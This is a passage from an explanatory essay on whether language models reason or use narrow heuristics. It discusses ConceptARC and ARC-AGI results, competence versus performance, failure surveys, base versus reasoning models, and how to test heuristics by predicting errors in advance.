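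The models might not have used the rules they wrote. Beger and colleagues checked whether the models' grids matched their written rules and found that they did in over 90% of the cases examined. A match is weak evidence that a model used its rule when the grid is correct, because several rules can produce the same correct grid, just as carrying the 1 gives the same total as the method Claude actually uses to add. A match is better evidence when the rule predicts a particular wrong grid and the model produces it.

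Even so, the result doesn't show that the models weren't reasoning. The rule that the missing shapes come first in an order of size and colour number is an inference from the examples, if an awkward one. Beger and colleagues were testing for *humanlike* abstraction, and they stress that they don't consider the unintended rules incorrect. They found that the scores overestimate how often models grasp the idea that a person would.

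Scores can also underestimate a model's reasoning. When the models received the puzzles as pictures, o3 got only 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. It often found the rule but couldn't apply it, partly because models struggled to read the size of a grid from an image.

Repeated runs raise another problem for the scope premise. The team ran each model three times on 48 of the puzzles, and its rule fall into the same category every time in only about 55% of cases. The overall proportions stayed stable, so the method a model uses on one run is some evidence of its tendencies but little evidence of the method it will use on the next run.

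### Failures without a missing capacity

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence from performance partly because people often fail at things they can do. Grzankowski and colleagues report that Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf list three ways in which a language model's performance can fall short of its competence. The task may demand something besides the capacity under test, such as writing out thousands of moves to solve a puzzle. The model may hit a computational limit. Or one mechanism may interfere with another, as when the plausibility of a conclusion outweighs a circuit that handles syllogisms by their form.

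How much a failure should lower our confidence that a model has a capacity depends on how much more likely the failure is without the capacity than with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is 80% sure that a model can reason about quantities. They think a model with this capacity would fail a certain test 10% of the time and one without it 60% of the time. After a failure, their confidence should fall to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.12), or 40%. But a model without access to the letters in a word will probably fail to count them whether or not it can count. If the probability of failure is 90% either way, their confidence should stay at 80%.

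Miscounting the r's in "strawberry" is a real weakness, but it is poor evidence about reasoning. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reports that counting remains difficult even for reasoning models, and that researchers trace this to how models divide text into tokens and keep track of positions, and to the training data.

Human parallels differ in that they concern errors that look like failures of thought. Besides the question about Moses and the Ark, Grzankowski and colleagues discuss an old riddle. A boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Models gave this answer even when someone changed the story so that the mother had died. Some users took the mistake as proof that models only regurgitate text.

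People make similar errors of association. After studying a list with words like "bed", "tired" and "dream", many confidently remember seeing "sleep", which was not on it. Nobody concludes that they can't reason. So a model that makes associative errors may also think in non-associative ways, but the comparison doesn't show that it does. To find out, it would help to know whether the model corrects itself when asked to read the riddle again.

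Grzankowski and colleagues also point out that anyone using the robustness strategy must decide what counts as a new problem. If a test differs from the training text only in its names, a model may still succeed from memory. But people also rely on practice with similar problems, so it would be unfair to demand completely new ones. Anyone using the strategy must also say what reasoning requires. If irrelevant details must never sway it, many people can't reason, but if it only has to work most of the time, most of the models in the experiments above can reason to some extent.

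The survey by Song and colleagues covers failures in many areas, including school mathematics, moral judgement and the physical world. One is the "reversal curse", in which a model that learned in training that A is B often can't answer that B is A. Others are robustness failures, in which a model's score falls when researchers reorder multiple-choice options, change the names in a story or rename the variables in a program.

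The survey attributes language models' failures to different causes. Researchers blame the reversal curse on training models to predict only the next word, never the previous one. They blame errors in arithmetic partly on the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found. If the failures do have separate causes, a long list of them doesn't support the scope premise, because it doesn't show that heuristics run the whole model. The reversal curse may not be a failure of inference at all, because a person who can recite a poem may be unable to say which line comes before a given one. A survey of failures also omits successes, so it can't show how often models fail. Song and colleagues say that they don't aim to settle whether models reason as people do.

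### How quickly the tests fell

Anyone who concluded in 2025 that language models in general can't solve unfamiliar puzzles would have had to withdraw the claim within about a year. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2019 to measure how well a system handles new problems using only basic ideas about objects, numbers and space. In 2024 the best program in a competition on these puzzles solved about 54%. Soon after, an early version of o3 solved 88% of a different set at its highest setting. Chollet and colleagues then introduced a harder test, ARC-AGI-2, and in May 2025 they reported that o3 scored 3.0% on it. In July 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

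ConceptARC has a similar history, although its puzzles were meant to be easy. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), GPT-4 scored 25% and people scored 91%. Two years later, o3 scored 77.1% without tools. That is above the human score of 73% given by Beger and colleagues, which is lower than the earlier 91% because they count only first attempts.

The pace of improvement makes it risky to assume that one generation's failures will carry over to the next, but it doesn't show what changed inside the models. Developers can train models on thousands of similar puzzles, so a test can contain new problems of a familiar kind. Beger and colleagues tested this in a small experiment with GPT-5.2, which is newer than the three models in their main study. They replaced each digit in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with a symbol, so that 0 became an exclamation mark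 and 3 an at sign. The puzzles stayed the same, since the digits were only names for colours, but the model's accuracy fell substantially on both tests in both runs.

If a model scores lower on ARC puzzles when unfamiliar symbols replace the usual digits, one possible explanation is that training on the puzzles fitted it to those digits and it uses numerical shortcuts. Another is that the unfamiliar symbols make the grid harder to read, as a person might read sheet music more slowly in an unfamiliar notation. These explanations would lead to different errors, since a model with a numerical shortcut should pick the wrong objects, while one that misreads the grid should also put cells in the wrong place.

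A score can't reveal a mechanism because different mechanisms can produce the same score. The heuristic that Baeumel and colleagues proposed for three-digit sums looks only one column ahead for a carry, so it has to guess when the tens digits add up to 9. Suppose that two models take a test with 100 sums of this kind and 100 others. One uses the heuristic, and the other uses the full method but slips on a quarter of all sums:

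| | Tens digits add up to 9 | Other sums | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the heuristic | 50 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 150 of 200 |
| Model with the full method and frequent slips | 75 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 150 of 200 |

Both score 75%. If the test had left out the sums whose tens digits add up to 9, the model with the heuristic would have scored 100% and looked much better at adding than the other.

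### From small models to commercial ones

The traced circuits come mostly from base models, and Chan and colleagues think that findings about these models don't automatically apply to models trained to follow instructions. They compare a base model to an image classifier trained only to tell benign from malignant tumours. If that classifier guessed the sex of older patients badly, researchers couldn't infer that a classifier trained to recognise patients' sex would have the same weakness. Similarly, a base model learns only to produce likely text. Later training rewards correct answers, so the mechanisms may change, and an error by an instruction-trained model is better evidence of a missing capacity than an error by a base model.

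Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, measured how much changes between a base model and a reasoning model. They used the network's internal activity to sort the sentences that reasoning models write into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or going back to try something else. For each kind, they found an adjustment to the base model's internal activity that makes it write such sentences. Then, as the base model solved mathematics problems, they used the reasoning model's activity to select an adjustment wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token.

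They tried this on nine pairs of models and measured how much of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model it closed. For four reasoning models trained by rewarding correct answers, it closed about 76% of the gap on average while adjusting only around 5–12% of the tokens. For four trained to imitate another model's written solutions, it closed about 11%. If a base model solved 40% of the problems and its reasoning version solved 80%, closing 76% of the gap would raise the base model to about 70%, and closing 11% would raise it to about 44%.

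Venhoff and colleagues conclude that training with rewards mainly teaches a model when to use abilities its base model already has, while training by imitation adds new ones. This gives some support to the idea that findings about base models carry over to models trained with rewards. But these abilities are broad habits, such as checking a result, and the experiment doesn't show that a particular circuit for sums or names survives the training. The largest models tested had 32 billion weights.

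Findings from circuit studies are even harder to extend to the leading commercial systems. According to Quanta Magazine's essay, their inner workings are trade secrets, so outsiders can't check whether a circuit from Llama3-8B exists in them. Anthropic's tracing of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a rare exception, but it covers an older model and a few tasks. Commercial models also write at length before they answer, whereas the models in most circuit studies answered at once. Kambhampati and Mitchell add that companies often surround a model with ordinary software that guides and checks its output. In that case, even a correct account of the network would explain only part of the system's success.

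### Predicting the errors first

A common weakness of the evidence so far is that researchers usually saw the errors first and then proposed a heuristic to explain them, as with the kiwis. A better test of the scope premise would be to propose the heuristic first and then check whether the model makes the predicted errors.

The researchers could start with the heuristic for three-digit sums and publish their predictions before running any tests. On sums whose tens digits add up to 9, a model that uses the heuristic should be right about half the time, and its wrong totals should be off by exactly 100. It should make few errors on other sums of the same size. The researchers would then put both kinds of sum into settings not used to find the heuristic, such as shop bills, stories and the middle of a longer calculation. They would test the base model in which they found the heuristic, its instruction-trained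 version and a reasoning model that writes out its steps.

The heuristic would have a wide scope if the predicted errors appeared in every setting that involves sums, and a narrow one if they appeared only in bare sums or vanished once the model wrote out its steps. If errors were equally common in sums where the heuristic predicts them and sums where it doesn't, that would count against the claim that the model uses the heuristic at all. With open models, the researchers could also switch off the components that implement the heuristic and check whether its characteristic errors disappear in the new settings too.

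The ARC puzzles can be used to test commercial systems without access to their internals. The researchers would ask a model for its rule, then renumber the colours at random and give it the same puzzle in a fresh conversation. Like Pfungst's blinders, this removes a possible cue without changing the problem. A model that removes the top and bottom objects should still remove the same ones, while a model that sorts shapes by colour number should remove different ones, which the researchers could predict. Because models' answers vary from run to run, the researchers would have to run each puzzle many times under both numberings and compare the errors.

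A handful of such tests would cover only the tasks that researchers chose, and they tend to choose tasks with a circuit that is easy to trace or a failure that is striking. Sceptics and believers could instead agree on a long list of tasks and test a random sample. Suppose they tested 20 and found that heuristics produced the answers in all of them. If fewer than 86% of the tasks on the list worked that way, the chance of this result would be below 5%. The result would therefore be strong evidence that the model uses heuristics for most tasks on the list. It would not rule out that the model reasons on some of the others, and one such task is enough to make the strong conclusion false.
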